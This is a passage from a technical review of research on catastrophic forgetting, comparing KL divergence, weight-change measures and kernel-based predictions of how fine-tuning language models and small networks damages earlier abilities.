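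In the language models, the quadratic fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. They also say they don't know why a larger output change on the new task should damage older abilities. One clue is that, in the small network, individual training steps that changed the digit outputs more also tended to point more directly towards higher loss on clothing.

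### How output change on one task can reveal damage to another

On the old task's own data, KL divergence is almost the same thing as forgetting. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which rises by

$$\sum_i y_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

on an old example with true label probabilities $y_i$. If the old network had learned those probabilities exactly, then $y_i=p_i$ and the rise in loss equals the KL divergence. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives this identity for tasks that the network has fully learned. A close fit between forgetting and KL divergence on old data would therefore be unremarkable. The finding of Shenfeld and colleagues is more interesting, and more useful, because their measure needs no old data.

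For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence on either task is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta ,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for that task's inputs. KL divergence is then itself a measure of weight change, one that counts each direction by its effect on the outputs. The new task's matrix gives the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used, while the old task's matrix governs forgetting. The two agree only if the move affects both tasks' outputs in a constant proportion.

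Suppose training changes the outputs on the new task by a KL divergence of 0.1. The divergence on the old task is also 0.1 if its outputs are equally sensitive to the weight change, and 0.5 if they are five times as sensitive. Within one experiment, the ratio of old-task to new-task divergence might be similar for every training method, and KL divergence on the new task would then predict forgetting very well. If the ratio varies between models or datasets, the same measure could predict forgetting poorly when researchers pool results across them.

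*CRAFT* (2026), which proposes a method for teaching language models several tasks in turn, similarly distinguishes divergence on the old task's prompts from divergence on the new task's. It proves that KL divergence on the old task's prompts sets an upper bound on forgetting. For example, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the average probability of a correct answer can't fall by more than the square root of half the average divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of at most 10 percentage points. The theory in *CRAFT* relates divergence on the new task's prompts to forgetting only through the ratio of the two tasks' sensitivities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also relies on a link between new-task divergence and forgetting, but makes it an explicit assumption.

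### Tests across models and datasets

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) provide the main counter-evidence in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen language models on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop on other tasks. They compared reinforcement learning with two supervised methods, one using a larger model's answers and the other using correct answers from the original model. Reinforcement learning again caused much less forgetting. For example, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's puzzle score by 60.4 points with no average drop on other tasks, while supervised training on the larger model's answers raised it by 25.5 points with an average drop of 36.4.

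The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering all their models, methods and datasets, but the 18 results they list for the two smallest models give the same figure. These are the results, with forgetting in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Own answers: forgetting | Larger model's answers: KL | Larger model's answers: forgetting | Reinforcement: KL | Reinforcement: forgetting |
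|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

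In every row, reinforcement learning has both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the higher divergence forgets more in only two of the six rows, so in these models KL divergence does no better than chance at ranking them.

The scale of the divergence also varies widely between tasks. The Llama model trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning has a divergence of 70.6 and slightly negative forgetting. The same model trained on its own answers to knowledge questions has a lower divergence of 39.3 but loses 34.6 points. No single limit on KL divergence would therefore be safe for every task.

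The correlation of 0.52 and the R² of 0.96 are not directly comparable. A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and its square is the R² of the best-fitting line, here 0.27. The R² of 0.96 comes from a curve fitted by Shenfeld and colleagues, and a curve can follow patterns that a line misses. For example, if KL divergences of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 came with forgetting of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, the correlation would be zero, but a quadratic would fit perfectly.

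The type of fit explains little of the gap, because a quadratic through the 18 results has an R² of only about 0.30. The difference in data probably matters more. The 0.96 comes from many versions of one small network on one pair of tasks, while the 0.52 pools two language models and three tasks. The correlation of 0.52 is also imprecise because it is based on only 18 results. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.79 if the results are treated as independent.

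Two other studies found that the relationship depends on the method or the data. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence and forgetting rose together when a model was trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. The two were not associated under reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it caused so little forgetting that there was little variation to predict.

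Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained language models on new documents in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. KL divergence correlated moderately with forgetting on one set of documents and often negatively on the other, though each correlation used only six results. After ordinary fine-tuning, a better predictor was how much an ability had improved during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The more an ability had improved, the more the model later lost it, with a correlation of about 0.9.

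Penalising KL divergence doesn't reliably reduce forgetting either. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced instruction-following, mathematics and coding ability about as much with such a penalty as without it. In most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning caused equally little forgetting with and without the penalty. They attribute this to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when they collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

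Chen and colleagues illustrate the limits of this protection with a simulation. The model's output distribution starts with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. The equivalent of reinforcement learning moves the nearer peak onto the new target and leaves the other in place. When the target is farther away, this training damages the old peak too. When the distribution starts with only one peak, it causes slightly more forgetting than the supervised equivalent. Learning from the model's own answers therefore seems safest when the model can already do something close to the new task.

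### Why the length of a move is not enough

Weight change can still be informative if the measure includes direction. *MixSD* compared measures with and without direction in three sizes of Qwen3 language model, using about 40 checkpoints of each. The squared distance the weights moved had correlations with forgetting of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. A measure of how much the weights moved in sensitive directions, as identified by the Fisher information, had correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The second measure was better at every size, but it left much of the variation in forgetting unexplained in two of the three models.

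The same paper changes the training targets to keep them close to the model's usual outputs. It builds each target answer word by word, choosing either the word the model would produce when shown the new fact or the word it would produce without it. In a four-billion-parameter model, ordinary supervised training on invented facts lowered the average score on five general tests from 82.6% to 43.2%. Choosing each option equally often kept the score at 77.5%, but the model recalled 89% of the facts instead of 100%.

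Learning from a model's own answers was less reliable in these experiments. When the smallest Qwen3 model generated its own answers and then learned from a better-informed copy of itself, its average score on general tests fell to 5.1%, compared with 14.3% after ordinary supervised training.

Peng and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the direction of updates because they deliberately made new-task updates align less with the directions to which the old task is sensitive. Some existing methods partly do this by removing the component of each update that would change how a layer responds to old inputs. Peng and colleagues also removed the component that would change a layer's outputs in ways that affect the old loss.

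In one such method, the extra step cut forgetting from 8.4 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Final average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.6%, although accuracy on each task just after learning it fell by 1.7 points. The weights still moved at least as far, so changing the direction of the updates was enough to prevent most of the remaining forgetting. This is hard to explain if the distance the weights move determines forgetting.

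The damage from a weight change of a given size also depends on the starting weights. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small language models from scratch on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. In Peng and colleagues' formula, which multiplies alignment, squared distance and average curvature, the greater damage corresponds roughly to higher average curvature.

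Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same trend. Springer and colleagues used the learning rate as a proxy for the size of the weight change but did not prove that the two correspond, so the noise experiment is the more direct test. They also fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a general test. A seven-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

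A network whose weights move further can forget less. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small transformers that had learned addition modulo 67, in which the sum starts again from 0 on reaching 67. Both answered every test question correctly, and their weight vectors had the same length. One was trained with the standard optimiser AdamW, and the other came from a sampling method that favours large regions of weight space where the training loss is about equally low.

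The researchers then made both networks memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train on the original data. Test accuracy on addition fell to about 75% in the AdamW network and about 95% in the sampled one, even though the sampled network's weights had changed direction more overall. In the layer that produces the attention queries, for instance, the cosine between old and new weights was 0.84 in the sampled network and 0.996 in the AdamW network.

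Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sampled network lay in a wide region of good solutions and could move a long way without leaving it. The experiment used only one starting network of each kind, and a few layers moved more in the AdamW network. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that distance moved predicts forgetting across networks that start from different weights. For one starting network and one direction, a longer move may still do more harm.

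### Predicting the damage before training

KL divergence on the new task is available only after at least some training. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use a formula that predicts how the old outputs will change before training starts. It treats the network as linear near its old weights and assumes that training minimises the squared error on the new task. The change in the old outputs is then

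$$\Delta f_{\text{old}}=-K_{\text{old,new}}\,K_{\text{new,new}}^{-1}\,r .$$

Here $r$ holds the old network's errors on the new examples, which are its outputs minus the correct ones. Each entry of a matrix $K$ measures how much a weight change that alters the output for one example also alters the output for another. The formula gives how much correcting the errors on the new task changes the network's outputs on the old one.

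The earlier linear model with one example per task provides a simple check of the formula. Its two inputs have length 1 and a cosine of $c$ between them, so $K_{\text{old,new}} = c$ and $K_{\text{new,new}} = 1$. The old model outputs $c$ on the new example, where the target is 1, so $r = c-1$. The formula gives a change of $c(1-c)$, the same as before.

The formula is exact when only a linear output layer is trained on top of a frozen network, because the model is then linear in the weights that change. For two frozen vision transformers on CIFAR-100, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction. They also agreed closely in small networks where all the weights were trained, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

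Predicting how much different pairs of tasks would interfere was harder. The rank correlation between the overall size of $K_{\text{old,new}}$ and forgetting was 0.88 on MNIST but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Hidekel and Raviv expect the formula to become less accurate when a deep network learns new features, when training uses cross-entropy, or when errors build up over many tasks. Most full updates of language models fall under these conditions. The formula also requires old inputs, which an engineer may no longer have.

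The same analysis suggests why a penalty on weight change can fail even when it targets the right weights. In a network with one output layer for all ten digits, elastic weight consolidation assigned importance to almost exactly the weights that matter according to the theory. During training on the new task, it roughly halved the change in the old outputs, but the reduction was about the same in the few directions that accounted for most of the forgetting as in all the others. Hidekel and Raviv instead penalised output changes in those few directions, using a small store of old images. Accuracy after five tasks was 77.9%, compared with 19.8% for elastic weight consolidation.

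The advantage depends on the shared output layer. On CIFAR-10 with a separate output layer for each task, elastic weight consolidation reached 88.4%, while the best output penalty of this kind reached 86.3%. A penalty on changes to all the old outputs reached 89.2%.

Changes in a network's internal activations may also signal forgetting. *Geometry of Forgetting* (Kazanskii, 2026) defines representation flux as how far an image's activations in the last hidden layer move from one pass through the data to the next. Kazanskii used flux to identify which images a network would start to misclassify over the same interval. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, flux scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on three benchmarks and 0.51 on Tiny ImageNet.

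Kazanskii also penalised changes in stored images' activations from their original values. Adding this penalty to ordinary replay of old images reduced forgetting on all four benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet, where flux had barely distinguished the forgotten images from the others, average forgetting fell from 56.9 to 50.9 points.
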